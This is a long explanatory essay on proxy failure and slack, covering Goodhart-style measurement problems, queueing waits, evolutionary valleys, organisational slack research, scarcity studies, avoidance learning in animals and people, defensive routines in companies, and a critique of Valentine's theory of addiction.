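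Another reader found the essay too pessimistic. The reader argued that most people function quite well, which suggests that most of the brain's proxies are good enough, and asked for a rough ratio of useful to useless proxies. The author answered that evolution seldom leaves a large margin of safety, so brains that were barely adequate in the past may do badly in a changed environment. This is a reason to expect some failures, but nobody in the exchange estimated how many.

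### Goals behind other goals

Weight is itself a proxy, perhaps for health. *nostalgebraist*, a forum post by Kaj_Sotala (2020), quotes an argument by the blogger of that name that the problem recurs at every level. Explaining why chasing a metric is bad means saying that the results are worse, which requires a standard for judging results. Nostalgebraist argues that any such standard, examined closely enough, has Goodhart problems too.

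Brendan Long replied that a goal can be well defined even if nobody can measure it. A charity that wants lower official COVID-19 case numbers could bribe people not to report cases, but a donor wants fewer actual cases. Kaj_Sotala answered that fewer cases is probably also a proxy, for preventing deaths or helping society, and that following the chain back far enough leads to something that is no longer well defined. From this, abramdemski concluded that anyone who writes down a "true goal" and a "proxy" has probably written down two proxies of different quality.

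Davidmanheim thought some of these cases involve a different problem. A child in a sweet shop who has one dollar and wants everything will be unhappy whatever they buy. This is because the child's wishes conflict, not because a measure has failed.

The regress is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have written down the final goal. But proxy failure is still a meaningful idea, because we can compare two measures without having a perfect third one. For example, tracking data showed that the pig bounty at Fort Benning was not shrinking the pig population, even though the number of pigs is hardly anyone's ultimate goal. Dagon, another participant, said that working out the range in which a measurement is good enough takes effort but is usually possible.

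A proxy can also be hard to satisfy without achieving the goal. A participant called betulaster had felt like a cheat for studying past papers to prepare for university exams. A professor replied that the only way to cheat on a good exam takes enough intelligence to pass it honestly. Perhaps few exams meet that standard, but when one does, studying for the test largely means learning the subject.

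### When dividing a task does no harm

Dividing a task is harmless if the parts don't affect one another and the goal is the sum of their results. If a company has three shops in distant towns and each raises its profit by $1,000, the company gains $3,000. But if two shops are in the same street, one may gain $1,000 by taking $900 from the other, and the company gains only $100 from the change.

Dividing a problem into parts can even help a search avoid local optima. Suppose a company has five departments, each with three yes-or-no decisions. If every decision might affect every other, finding the best combination could take 2¹⁵ = 32,768 trials. If decisions interact only within a department, each department can test its own eight combinations, for a total of 40 trials. The departments can then find the best state for the whole company without consulting one another.

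When parts do affect one another, a manager can charge each part for the costs it imposes on the rest. Suppose the first station on the production line earns $1 for each unit it makes but pays $1.50 for each unit it adds to the queue. At 6 units an hour it earns $6, at 10 it earns $4 and at 14 it earns $2, so it earns most at the rate that is best for the factory. The manager has to know where the queue forms and keep the charge up to date, because the bottleneck may move.

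John and colleagues argue that pressure at the top of a hierarchy limits failure at every level below. They call this a proxy cascade. The head of sales, judged by revenue, has a reason to stop counting calls if short calls reduce revenue. If the department inflates its revenue with an accounting trick, senior managers have a reason to intervene before the company runs out of money.

This correction can be slow and incomplete. At the American bank Wells Fargo, strong sales incentives led staff to open accounts for customers without their knowledge. John and colleagues suggest that such failures can occur because the market has not yet had time to react to a new way of gaming the measures. A profitable company may also tolerate a wasteful department for years if the loss is small. Correction is quicker when a measure's failure is easy to notice, and the blog post *trying to do something you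 probably shouldn't* asks whether organisations can choose measures whose failures are easy to diagnose.

The cascade also corrects only towards what the top level rewards. A company can make all its departments serve profit and still pollute a river, because the harm falls on people downstream and doesn't appear in the company's accounts. Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the damage, such as a tax on carbon dioxide emissions. It works like the charge for adding to the queue, but a government has to impose it because no one inside the company has a financial reason to.

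## Slack: what spare room does for a system

The restaurant stuck at its local optimum could raise its earnings from $6,000 to $8,000 a week by changing its menu, then its service, then its seating. If each change takes a week, the owner earns $800 less in the first week, $200 less in the second and $2,000 more in every week after that. An owner who spends the full $6,000 a week on rent and wages would need $1,000 in savings to get through the first two weeks, even if they knew the changes would work.

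Those savings are a form of slack, the room to act that is left when constraints do not bind. Mathematicians turn a constraint such as x ≤ b into an equation by adding a slack variable, x + s = b, where s cannot be negative. The constraint binds when s is zero. In project management, a task's slack is how late it can run without delaying anything else.

Spare capacity is mostly useful when demand, costs or the goal changes. A simple optimisation model misses this value because it treats all three as known and fixed. In such a model, if a constraint doesn't bind at the best solution, loosening it slightly changes nothing, so one more unit of the resource has a value of zero. A manager who trusts this calculation will sell the spare machine.

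Slack can also delay the damage from a partial proxy. In Neth's example, maximising happiness began to reduce beauty only once the spare resources had run out.

### What slack permits, and how people lose it

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz extended the idea to everyday life in a September 2017 essay. *Slack*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, gives his definition, "absence of binding constraints on behavior". His capital S recalls the Church of the SubGenius, a parody religion that promises its followers Slack.

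According to Mowshowitz, a person with slack can survive a mistake, explore, turn down a bad deal and wait for a better one. They can also plan for the long term and do things for fun. He also connects slack with honesty and loyalty, since telling the truth or standing by a friend is easier for someone who can withstand the consequences.

Mowshowitz most dislikes the phrase "you can afford it". Suppose a household has $500 left over each month and is considering a $100 monthly subscription. It can afford the subscription. It can also afford four more, but then a broken boiler means debt. Each subscription is affordable, but judging them only on that basis overlooks the need to keep money spare for emergencies. Mowshowitz recommends asking whether a thing is worth its price, and using affordability only to rule things out.

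Other people can also use up slack. If a workplace gives extra tasks to anyone with free time, its staff learn to look busy. Mobile phones at first let people leave the house while waiting for an important call, but employers and friends soon expected an answer at any hour.

The essay offers these as observations, without data, and gives no way to tell how much slack is enough. Some readers said that they worked best when busy and that they wasted their free weekends.

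### Why full schedules mean long waits

Utilisation, the share of time that a machine, bed or person is in use, is a common proxy for efficiency. The unused share is slack, so raising utilisation reduces slack.

On the production line, the queue grew because the first station made more than the second could handle. A queue can also form where capacity is sufficient on average, because customers arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. The simplest model has one server, who takes customers in order of arrival. They arrive at random at a constant average rate, service times follow an exponential distribution, and nobody gives up. If the server is busy a fraction u of the time, the average number of customers present is u/(1 − u). A new arrival must wait for all of them, and each still needs one average service time. (With an exponential distribution, this is true even of the customer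 already being served.) The average wait, in service times, is therefore also

u / (1 − u).

| Utilisation | Idle minutes per hour | Average wait in service times | Average wait if service takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 12 | 4 | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 6 | 9 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 95% | 3 | 19 | 3 hours 10 minutes |

Raising utilisation from 80% to 90% cuts idle time by 6 minutes an hour and adds 50 minutes to the average wait. Raising it from 90% to 95% cuts idle time by another 3 minutes an hour and adds another 100 minutes to the wait. A manager judged by utilisation scores better each time, because the score doesn't include waiting time.

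The model has no threshold that marks the ideal load, though rules of thumb often put it at 60% or 80%. The number of customers served keeps rising with utilisation, while the wait lengthens ever faster. The best level depends on how much waiting matters, how irregular the demand is and how many servers share the queue. If every service takes the same time, the wait halves. A dentist with punctual patients and appointments of fixed length could work almost without a break and keep nobody waiting. If ten servers share one queue at 90% utilisation, the wait drops from 9 service times to about 0.7.

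*Scarcity* (2013), by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir, describes St John's, a hospital in Missouri whose operating rooms were fully booked. Emergencies made up about a fifth of the load, and each one pushed planned operations into the evening or night. After the hospital began keeping one room free for unplanned cases, it fitted in about 5% more operations overall, and the number performed after 3 p.m. fell by 45%. The empty room may not explain the whole improvement, because this is a before-and-after account of one hospital, and separating emergencies from planned surgery also made the planned schedule more regular.

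### The eye that needs three parts

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander applied the idea to competition in *Studies On Slack* (2020). He imagines a planet of eyeless animals that could evolve an eye only by acquiring three parts in order. A complete eye would be a huge advantage, but having only one or two parts is useless, and each part makes the animal need 1% more food.

If the fittest animal always wins, an animal with only the first part of an eye loses to its blind neighbours and leaves no descendants to acquire the second. If chance matters more, the line may last long enough to gain all three parts. Alexander suggests this could happen, for example, if a disaster left empty land with food for everyone, or if a small group lived cut off in a mountain valley. Competition is still necessary once the eye is complete, because without it the animals with eyes would have no advantage and would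 remain rare.

Population genetics can put numbers on the valley. Suppose a population has a constant size N, each animal carries one copy of each gene, and a new mutation reduces its carrier's expected number of offspring by a small fraction c. The probability that the mutation eventually spreads to the whole population by chance is approximately

(e^(2c) − 1) / (e^(2cN) − 1).

With c = 1%, this probability is about 0.3% in an isolated valley with a population of 100, compared with 1% for a neutral mutation. On an open plain with a population of 1,000, the harmful mutation's probability falls to about 4 in 100 billion, so the same small disadvantage almost rules it out.

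In standard theory, as in the story, chance can establish a slightly harmful mutation in a small population. The eye is not a real example, as Alexander acknowledges, because on Earth each stage probably helped. Nilsson and Pelger (1994) modelled the path from a flat light-sensitive patch to an eye with a lens as a long series of small changes, each of which sharpened the image.

Biologists disagree about how often populations evolve through a less fit stage to reach a fitter one. In the 1930s, Sewall Wright proposed that species divided into small groups could do this by chance, but Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997) found little evidence that his process had been a major cause of adaptation. The best evidence that less fit stages can help comes from simulations. Covert and colleagues (2013) studied self-copying computer programs that mutate and compete, and compared ordinary populations with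 ones in which they blocked every harmful mutation. The ordinary populations ended up fitter, because some harmful mutations had made later improvements possible.

A large population can also evolve both eye parts without any relief from competition, though strong competition makes this harder. If one birth in a million produces the first part and that part reduces fitness by 1%, about one animal in 10,000 will carry it at any time, because new carriers appear as fast as selection removes old ones. In a population of a billion, that is 100,000 carriers, and any of their offspring may acquire the second part.

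### Institutions that shelter the unfinished

No animal on Alexander's planet can relax the competition by itself, since one that competed less would lose, but people can relax it through shared rules. Alexander compares two researchers whose jobs are reviewed every year. One has five fashionable papers. The other is halfway through the first part of a programme that may lead to a major discovery, and will lose the job unless a rule such as tenure protects them. Universities also compete with one another, so those with better rules should do better, and others may copy their rules.

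This argument depends on selection among groups, and Alexander is somewhat too pessimistic about one experiment on it. He writes that when scientists selected groups of insects for low numbers, the insects became cannibals instead of having fewer offspring. Michael Wade's 1976 study of flour beetles found more cannibalism in some of these groups, but also other ways of keeping numbers down.

His most detailed case from industry is Japanese cars. After the Second World War, Japan put high tariffs on foreign cars, which gave firms such as Toyota time to develop their own production methods. America's lower tariffs then let the improved cars win customers there, and American firms had to adapt. A monopoly can protect a firm in a similar way. Bell Labs, which belonged to the telephone monopoly AT&T, invented the transistor, and Xerox developed the graphical user interface while it dominated photocopying,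 though it didn't profit much from the personal computer.

Alexander offers this history tentatively, and he chose cases in which something good emerged. A tariff gives a company time, but the company may not use it to improve. India protected its carmakers too, and the Hindustan Ambassador, based on a British car of the 1950s, remained in production with few major changes until 2014.

A reader called phi similarly objected in the comments on *Studies On Slack* that slack helps only if the people who have it want to do good work. Phi argued that a selfish researcher with a secure job will play video games, and a selfish monopolist will buy a yacht. In the example of the eye, by contrast, slack acts through random variation, and nobody's intentions matter.

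Slack can be worthwhile even if most people waste it. Suppose researchers spend 40 hours a week on the papers they need to keep their jobs, and a university lowers its requirement so that they need only 30. An hour of routine work is worth 1 unit, and an hour of ambitious work is worth 3 on average. If a fraction p of researchers spend the free hours on ambitious work and the rest do nothing useful, then per researcher the university loses 10 units of routine work and gains 30p units of ambitious work. The change is worthwhile if more than a third of researchers use the time well. If ambitious work is worth 20 units an hour, the university breaks even when one in twenty do.

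### Slack in companies

Management researchers have argued over what slack does for a firm since 1963, when Cyert and March defined organisational slack as the resources a firm has beyond the payments needed to maintain it. *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning* (Suzuki, 2013) reviews the dispute. Some researchers argue that spare resources let managers try projects that a tight budget would rule out. Agency theorists regard slack as waste that managers may spend on pleasant offices or pointless acquisitions, because shareholders cannot easily monitor how they use it.

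Slack can help or hurt innovation, depending on how much there is. In *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (1996), Nohria and Gulati studied 264 departments of two multinational corporations and report an inverted U, with the most innovation at intermediate levels of slack. They propose that slack encourages experiments but weakens discipline over them. Suppose a department with little slack runs 4 experiments and manages 80% of them well, one with moderate slack runs 10 and manages 60% well, and one with a lot of slack runs 16 and manages 30% well. The departments would then have about 3, 6 and 5 well-run experiments respectively. In *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (1997), Nohria and Gulati conclude that managers should avoid both extremes.

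Later results are more mixed. Marlin and Geiger (2015), in *A reexamination of the organizational slack and innovation relationship*, grouped 437 manufacturing firms by their combinations of slack. Firms with moderately high levels of several kinds innovated more, and those with low levels innovated least. *The impact of firm resources on innovation*, however, reports less innovation in firms with more spare resources or more spare staff, although spare cash helped large firms. Heubeck and Meckl (2023), in *Does board composition matter for innovation?*, found that the link between slack and innovation in Nasdaq-100 companies was weaker where boards were larger and more independent.

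Some of this disagreement may come from differences in measurement. Researchers have counted cash, idle machines and surplus staff as slack, and patents, research spending and managers' reports as innovation. Research spending is a particularly poor proxy here, because a firm with spare money can raise it without inventing anything.

The evidence on financial performance is more consistent. *Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (2004) combined 66 studies and found that firms with more slack tended to perform better, whichever of three kinds of slack the studies measured. But success also leaves firms with spare money, which probably explains part of the association. *Organizational slack*, a study of 529 Taiwanese technology companies, however, found a U-shaped relationship, in which firms with a moderate amount of slack performed worst. Carnes, Xu and colleagues argue in *How Competitive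 Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship* that the effect depends on how a firm uses its slack when competing.

Suzuki suggests that slack reduces one kind of innovation and increases another. A firm usually looks for improvements to its existing products when results disappoint. Slack cushions the results, so the firm looks less hard. Slack also lets the firm search for something new with no immediate payoff. A study that adds the two kinds together could therefore find that slack increases innovation, reduces it or has no effect. Suzuki derives this from earlier work and does not test it.

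University holidays offer better evidence on cause and effect because they provide free time on a fixed calendar. In *Slack Time and Innovation*, Goldfarb, Agrawal and colleagues (2019) compared projects posted on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter during university holidays and during term. More projects appeared in university areas during the holidays, and the increase was largest among very good and very bad projects. When people have more free time, they put more effort into their best ideas and also try ideas they would otherwise have dropped. This is worthwhile if somebody can easily discard the failures.

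Some companies have deliberately set aside such time. MIT's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?* says that 3M has let employees spend 15% of their paid time on side projects since 1948, and credits the policy with the Post-it Note. Google credited a similar 20% rule with Gmail, but its commitment to the rule reportedly wavered. Although these successes are famous, nobody has published a full count of the hours that produced nothing.

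### Scarcity and attention

Mullainathan and Shafir argue that people who lack slack in money or time also have less attention for everything else, because the shortage occupies their minds. In the best-known test, Mani and colleagues (2013) asked shoppers in New Jersey to think about an imaginary car repair and then gave them reasoning problems. Richer and poorer shoppers did about equally well when the repair cost $150, but the poorer ones did worse when it cost $1,500. The researchers also tested 464 sugar-cane farmers in India, who scored lower before the harvest, when money was short, than after it. Valentine, a writer on LessWrong, claims that inner conflict consumes slack too.

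Attempts to replicate these findings have had mixed results. Wicherts and Scholten (2013) reanalysed the shopping experiments using people's actual incomes instead of dividing them into rich and poor, and the effect was no longer statistically significant in the main experiments. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) found that low-income Americans did no worse in cognitive tests just before payday than just after it. In an earlier laboratory study by Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir, players with few guesses in a word game had seemed more mentally tired afterwards, but Camerer and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce this. When Shah and colleagues then repeated their own experiments, the tiredness did not reappear, but players short of resources again borrowed too much from later rounds. O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies of scarcity, of which some clearly replicated and others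 clearly did not.

A field experiment by Kaur and colleagues gives the idea firmer support. They paid some low-income factory workers in India part of their wages early, without changing the total. These workers paid off debts, then produced 7% more and made fewer careless mistakes. Money worries can therefore impair work, at least among people who are very short of cash. The broader claim that any kind of scarcity makes people think less well has much less support.

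Somebody has to notice when a proxy is failing, and that takes attention. In *Slack gives you space to notice/reflect on subtle things*, Raemon, a member of a small software team, describes a period when the team took on too many difficult projects at once. A colleague told him that the main purpose of slack is to leave room for noticing subtle things and thinking about them. Although this is one team's experience, it fits a manager who has time to read the monthly figures but not to ask where they came from.

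### Slack that protects a failing measure

The argument against slack is that it lets systems drift. John and colleagues suggest that when proxy failure lasts, there may be slack in the pressures that should correct it. For example, large reserves can let a firm keep using a misleading indicator for years.

According to Cyert and March, a company lets costs grow in good years, which hides how well it could be doing, then trims those costs in bad years and still meets its targets. Its results stay steady, so managers have little reason to look for the cause of a decline. *The silence of the slacked* (2025) argues that the slack that protects a firm from outside shocks can also make important outside signals harder to notice.

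But a bad proxy can also survive under heavy pressure. John and colleagues recount that Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation, but no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy. Princeton lacked the slack to abandon a failing proxy while its competitors kept theirs. John and colleagues also point out that a regulator may sensibly keep a poor measure if a better one would cost too much. A bad proxy's survival is therefore weak evidence of slack unless someone has ruled out these other explanations.

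### Whose slack helps and whose harms

"Slack" here has two meanings, spare resources and freedom from correction. They often go together, because money in the bank provides both, but a system can have one without the other.

In a school judged by test scores, if a teacher must spend every hour on test preparation to keep the job, subjects outside the test get no time. A free hour makes it possible to teach them, but it helps the pupils only if the teacher cares about their education, which is phi's objection again. Pressure also affects who stays in the profession. If only the teachers whose pupils score highest keep their jobs, those who refuse to drill their pupils leave, and the school loses the people most likely to use a free hour well.

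The head teacher needs a different kind of room, namely spare money and time for visiting lessons, following pupils after they leave, and waiting for better evidence. Journal editors face the same problem when they choose papers. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that they want to know whether a result will replicate, but must decide before anyone can find out. Competition for quick decisions favours proxies that are available early. Early stopping in machine learning is also a form of slack, because it leaves some optimisation pressure unused.

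Harm is most likely when the people who choose a measure don't bear its consequences. A ministry that no voter or parent can challenge may keep a useless test indefinitely, and giving it more money won't correct this. Meanwhile, the people it measures may have no slack.

One party's slack can depend on another's lack of it. Alexander imagines that Boeing sells poor aircraft at high prices. A newcomer could take its customers by building better aircraft, but would first have to lose money for years while it built factories. Few firms can afford that, so Boeing doesn't have to improve its aircraft or lower its prices. Investors who finance the newcomer give it slack and take some away from Boeing.

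Governments have sometimes tried to give companies spare resources without shielding them from correction. From the 1960s, South Korea gave selected companies cheap loans and a protected home market, but tied continued support to their exports. Exports were a proxy for competence, and companies could raise them by selling abroad at a loss. But exports were still harder to fake than domestic sales, because foreign customers could buy elsewhere. Economists disagree about how much of South Korea's growth the policy explains.

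## Avoidance routines: removing the warning and leaving the cause

Slack gives people room to notice that something is wrong, but they can also learn avoidance routines, which are repeated actions that remove an unpleasant signal and leave its cause in place. Suppose someone with a decaying tooth takes a painkiller and the ache stops. The relief makes them more likely to take a painkiller the next time it aches. The tooth goes on decaying, so the ache returns, and they take another.

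Psychologists call the effect of relief negative reinforcement. The action becomes more frequent (reinforcement) because it removes something unpleasant (negative). Punishment makes an action less frequent. The painkiller also brings relief sooner, within the hour, while a visit to the dentist is unpleasant at first and helps later.

### Comfort as a proxy for health

If the goal is a healthy tooth, the absence of pain is usually a reasonable proxy, since a tooth that hurts is more likely to need treatment than one that doesn't. A filling improves both the tooth and the person's comfort, but a painkiller improves only the comfort. After a week of painkillers, the person can tell very little about the tooth from the absence of pain.

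In Garrabrant's example of causal Goodhart, a person avoids the doctor and so prevents any warning of illness from reaching them. Suppose 5% of people have a hidden illness, and a check-up detects 80% of these cases and never raises a false alarm. Among people without a diagnosis, those who had the check-up have about a 1% chance of being ill, while those who skipped it still have a 5% chance.

Avoidance can also make the next signal worse. Armfield and colleagues (2007) surveyed Australians about dental care and found that people with greater fear of the dentist tended to put off visits, need more treatment, and go only when something was wrong. Such visits are more likely to hurt, which would confirm the fear. A single survey cannot establish whether the fear or the avoidance came first.

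Sometimes the warning fades without any avoidance routine. Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) limited volunteers to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. Their performance on an attention test kept getting worse, but after the first few days their reported sleepiness rose only slightly.

### Why the dogs kept jumping

Psychologists first studied avoidance in animals. In a typical experiment, a buzzer sounds, and a dog gets an electric shock a few seconds later unless it jumps over a barrier. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes why this was puzzling. A dog that jumps in time gets no shock, so nothing seems to reward the jump. Orval Mowrer proposed that the dog first learns to fear the buzzer because shocks follow it. Jumping then gets the dog away from the buzzer or turns it off, and the drop in fear rewards the jump.

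If fear drives the jumping, a dog that is no longer afraid should stop. Solomon and colleagues (1953) sounded the buzzer many times without a shock, which normally makes fear fade, but the dogs kept jumping. Later theories hold that the dog still expects a shock if it stays where it is, and because it jumps every time, it never learns that the shocks have stopped.

Krypotos and colleagues also discuss the Rescorla–Wagner model, in which an animal learns only when something surprises it. In a simplified version, each trial changes the dog's expectation of a shock from V to

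V + a(R − V),

where R is 1 if a shock comes and 0 if it doesn't, and a is the speed of learning. Suppose V, the expectation of a shock if the dog stays put, starts at 0.9, and a is 0.3. After eight trials of staying put without a shock, V has fallen to about 0.05. A dog that jumps in six of the eight trials gets only two chances to learn, and its V falls only to 0.44. If it jumps every time, V remains at 0.9, however calm the dog looks.

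In the first experiment in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (Vervliet and Indekeu, 2015), 20 volunteers looked at pictures of an office with a desk lamp. A blue light meant that an uncomfortable shock was coming, and a yellow light meant no shock. As the volunteers learned that they could cancel the shock by clicking a red button, they rated the blue light as less and less dangerous.

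The researchers then removed the button and stopped the shocks. Danger ratings rose back to roughly their original level, then fell as the blue light kept appearing without a shock. When the button returned, the volunteers clicked again, but somewhat less than before. After the researchers removed it a second time, danger ratings rose again. In a second experiment, telling people not to click reduced later clicking more than removing the button did.

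The volunteers' earlier calm therefore depended on having the button. But clicking it had no downside, and they had no guarantee that the shocks were over, so it was also a sensible precaution. People avoid less when avoidance has a downside. In *Predicting Emotional Distress, Based on Acquisition, Extinction, Avoidance, and Generalization Learning*, average avoidance of the danger signal was 1.68 standard deviations above zero when avoidance had no downside, and 0.70 when it had one. *A dimensional measure of safety behavior* reports two experiments in which a competing reward led people to avoid less. They expected more shocks at first, but because they took the risk, they could learn when the danger had passed.

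Volunteers in *Costly pain avoidance and its impact on the modulation and extinction* kept avoiding even after their choice had led to unexpected pain. This may be because relief lasts longer in some people. Relief normally weakens as people come to expect no harm, but *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* suggests that this does not happen in patients with anxiety disorders, though it calls the idea speculative.

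Avoiding a threat need not prevent an animal from later learning that it is gone. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* reports this result in rats that had previously avoided a threat.

### Avoiding feelings

People also try to avoid their own emotions, thoughts and memories, which psychologists call experiential avoidance. *Experiential avoidance in depression, anxiety, obsessive-compulsive related, and posttraumatic stress disorders* (Akbari, Seydavi and colleagues, 2022) combined 441 studies with 135,347 participants. Experiential avoidance correlated with depressive symptoms at 0.56 and with anxiety at 0.51. The weakest reported correlation was 0.34, with panic and agoraphobia.

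A correlation of 0.56 means that differences in one measure account for about 31% of the variation in the other. This correlation does not show that avoidance causes depression, because depressed people may have more feelings they want to avoid. Most of these studies also used questionnaires that treat avoidance as a general trait, and someone in distress may give gloomy answers to questions about both avoidance and depression.

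The link is much weaker when researchers use other measures. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* compared questionnaire scores with choices in a task where people could avoid something unpleasant. The rank correlation had a magnitude of only 0.06 in the first sample, and the replication found no significant link. Among patients with blood cancers, *The impact of experiential avoidance on anxiety and depressive disorders* found correlations of 0.14 to 0.28 between experiential avoidance and depressive disorders. The loop clearly exists in the laboratory, but it is uncertain how much everyday depression and anxiety it explains.

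### Breaking the loop

In exposure treatment, a patient repeatedly faces what they fear without escaping. Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues (2008) combined 33 randomised trials of treatments for specific phobias, such as fear of spiders or heights. Patients who received exposure did about one standard deviation better than untreated patients, and about half a standard deviation better than those given a placebo treatment.

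Foa and colleagues (1984) tested the two halves of the treatment separately and together in 32 patients who washed compulsively. One group touched things they considered contaminated but could still wash afterwards. A second group had to stop their washing rituals but did not deliberately touch such things, and a third group did both. Exposure mainly reduced anxiety, stopping the rituals mainly reduced washing, and patients who did both improved most.

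A subtle avoidance routine can continue during treatment. Someone who is afraid of panicking on a plane may fly with a pill in their pocket, stay calm, and conclude that the pill made the flight safe. Therapists have also used comfort as a proxy. Mowrer's theory implied that a patient should stay in the frightening situation until the fear had fallen, because leaving earlier would reward escape. But Krypotos and colleagues cite studies in which patients improved about equally whether they left while their fear was high or low.

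Vervliet and Indekeu note that a fair number of patients do not respond to exposure or later relapse. Their own results suggest one reason is that a person can lose the fear but keep the habit of avoiding, which may then revive the fear.

### How organisations silence bad news

The organisational theorist Chris Argyris described similar behaviour in companies, which he called defensive routines. These are actions or policies that protect people from embarrassment or threat but also stop them from finding and removing the cause.

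In *Double Loop Learning in Organizations* (1977), Argyris describes a large corporation that lost more than $100 million on a product. At least five people knew it was failing six years before senior managers dropped it. Plant managers had reported the production problems, but the middle managers above them thought the reports too blunt for executives who were enthusiastic about the product. They softened the news and passed it up a little at a time. Each softened report spared someone an awkward conversation, and the company kept making the product.

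Argyris argued that such routines are hard to challenge because pointing one out causes the embarrassment it exists to prevent. For example, a manager tells staff to take risks but avoid mistakes, then behaves as if this were consistent. Nobody may mention the contradiction or the fact that discussing it is forbidden.

Case studies like this are written in hindsight. Successful products probably have early doubters too, but nobody investigates why their warnings went unheard. Amy Edmondson's (1996) study of eight hospital units gives more direct evidence that a lack of reported problems is a poor proxy for safety. Units with better leadership and working relationships recorded more medication errors. She concluded that their nurses were probably more willing to report mistakes. A hospital that rewarded low error counts could therefore have rewarded the units that hid the most errors.

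### Shifting the burden

Some remedies relieve a symptom but weaken the system's ability to solve the underlying problem. Peter Senge calls this pattern "shifting the burden" in *The Fifth Discipline* (1990), and Donella Meadows describes it in *Thinking in Systems* (2008). The problem has a quick remedy for the symptom and a slower one for the cause, and using the quick one removes the pressure to use the slower one. The quick remedy may also damage whatever used to keep the problem in check, so that each use makes the next more necessary.

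The agronomist Teodoro Boza Barducci documented what happened after cotton growers in Peru's Cañete Valley began using new synthetic insecticides such as DDT in 1949. Yields rose from about 490 kilograms per hectare in 1950 to about 730 in 1954. But the sprays also killed the insects that ate the pests, the pests became resistant, and new pests appeared. Growers sprayed more and more often, eventually about every three days, and by 1956 yields had fallen to about 330 kilograms per hectare.

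The valley then banned most of the synthetic insecticides, brought back the pests' natural enemies and changed its planting practices. Yields rose to about 530 kilograms the next year and later passed their earlier peak. The growers changed several things at once, so the recovery does not show how much each change contributed. A painkiller leaves a decaying tooth as it was, but the insecticide destroyed the valley's own pest control, which makes this a case of shifting the burden rather than simply ignoring a cause.

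### Valentine's account of addiction

Valentine (2022), in *Slack matters more than any outcome*, gives the avoidance loop a central place in a much broader theory. The essay uses "addiction" for a structure with three parts:

1. An unwelcome experience keeps arising.
2. Some behaviour temporarily distracts the person from it.
3. The behaviour does not address the reason it arises.

Each round of relief makes the distraction more tempting, until it becomes automatic. Valentine describes people as "addicted from, not addicted to", meaning that what they are escaping matters more than what they consume. One example is Valentine's own habit of ending up on social media or YouTube when feeling listless and lonely. Blocking those sites only made Valentine better at disabling the blockers, and made pornography and Minesweeper more tempting.

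The main example is someone who drinks coffee to wake up, having decided that they ought to have more energy than they do. Valentine points out that this person would find the energy if their house were on fire, and asks why an important piece of work doesn't have the same effect. The coffee drinker skips this question and overrides the tiredness. The brain adapts by growing more receptors for adenosine, a chemical involved in sleepiness, and the person ends up needing coffee just to function. Getting through the days of tiredness and headaches after quitting would take slack, and the habit has already used some of it up.

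Valentine sees the same conflict wherever someone forces a result on something that can adapt, instead of finding out why it resists. For example, one partner in a couple presses for closeness, the other withdraws, and the first presses harder. A person who makes themselves clean the bathroom may become irritable with everyone else. Valentine also applies the idea to political conflict.

According to the essay, forcing has four drawbacks. The fight becomes a permanent part of the system, and fighting itself takes a lot of effort. If the resisting side has a point, nobody hears it. If that side is merely misinformed, it doesn't know that, so it fights as hard as it can.

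Valentine calls the accumulated result "adaptive entropy", by analogy with energy that is no longer available to do work. A problem that has it tends to get worse when people try to solve it directly. Valentine says the analogy is imperfect because people can reduce adaptive entropy. They do so by giving up their attachment to a particular outcome and finding out what the resistance is protecting. In one exercise, a person watches their breathing without changing it, notices where they are still making an effort, and tries to learn what the effort is for.

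Valentine concludes that trying to solve a problem of this kind without first reducing adaptive entropy is at best useless, and counts climate change, obesity, homelessness and the risks of AI among these problems. Valentine accepts that addiction may help someone become an Olympic athlete, but argues that the world would be better off if some potential athletes failed and everyone had more breathing room.

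The essay can be read as an account of proxy failure, though Valentine doesn't present it that way. One commenter did compare it to Goodhart's law. On this reading, feeling alert is a proxy for being rested, and the outcome someone insists on is a proxy for what they care about. The second comparison doesn't always fit, because a person who forces themselves to clean the bathroom does get a clean bathroom, and their irritability is a side effect of reaching the goal.

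### When force works

A long reader review below *Slack matters more than any outcome* accepts that the loop is real but considers the rejection of force overstated. Force can settle the matter when the other side is much weaker. A state that monopolises violence has to pay for police and soldiers, but everyone else can put down their weapons, which gives them slack. The reviewer adds that the attempt can fail, as in the war on drugs.

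The reviewer's other counterexamples involve different kinds of effort. A job applicant may need to bargain hard to show that they can do so for an employer. Competition between companies is often wasteful, but it also pushes them to improve. Digging a ditch or paying a bill usually requires no inquiry into anyone's deeper goals. The reviewer worries that readers will conclude that all deliberate effort is futile.

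In a related objection, another reader compared forcing to an inefficient steam engine, which pollutes the air but also carries people and goods, and may eventually pay for a cleaner engine. Whether the benefits exceed the pollution depends on the size of each, which the essay does not estimate. Valentine agreed that force can sometimes leave a system better off, but doubted that this would often happen in the world as it is.

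Another reader suggested that a distraction can accidentally solve the problem. Someone who exercises obsessively to avoid thinking about a troubled relationship may gain the energy and confidence to deal with it. Valentine liked this point and had no ready answer.

A third exchange showed a weakness in the theory. A reader proposed that some addictions begin with attraction, as when a student drops out of school to play a new video game professionally. Valentine replied that such a student would probably be escaping some inner discomfort. But almost everyone has some discomfort, so the same reply could be given to almost any counterexample. Testing the claim would require measuring people's discomfort before the habit begins and checking whether it predicts who develops the habit.

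### What research says about coffee

Caffeine fits the loop fairly well. It blocks the receptors through which adenosine makes people sleepy, so it weakens the signal of tiredness without supplying energy or replacing sleep. The burning house is a less useful comparison, because an emergency can wake someone up for a while but does not reduce their need for sleep.

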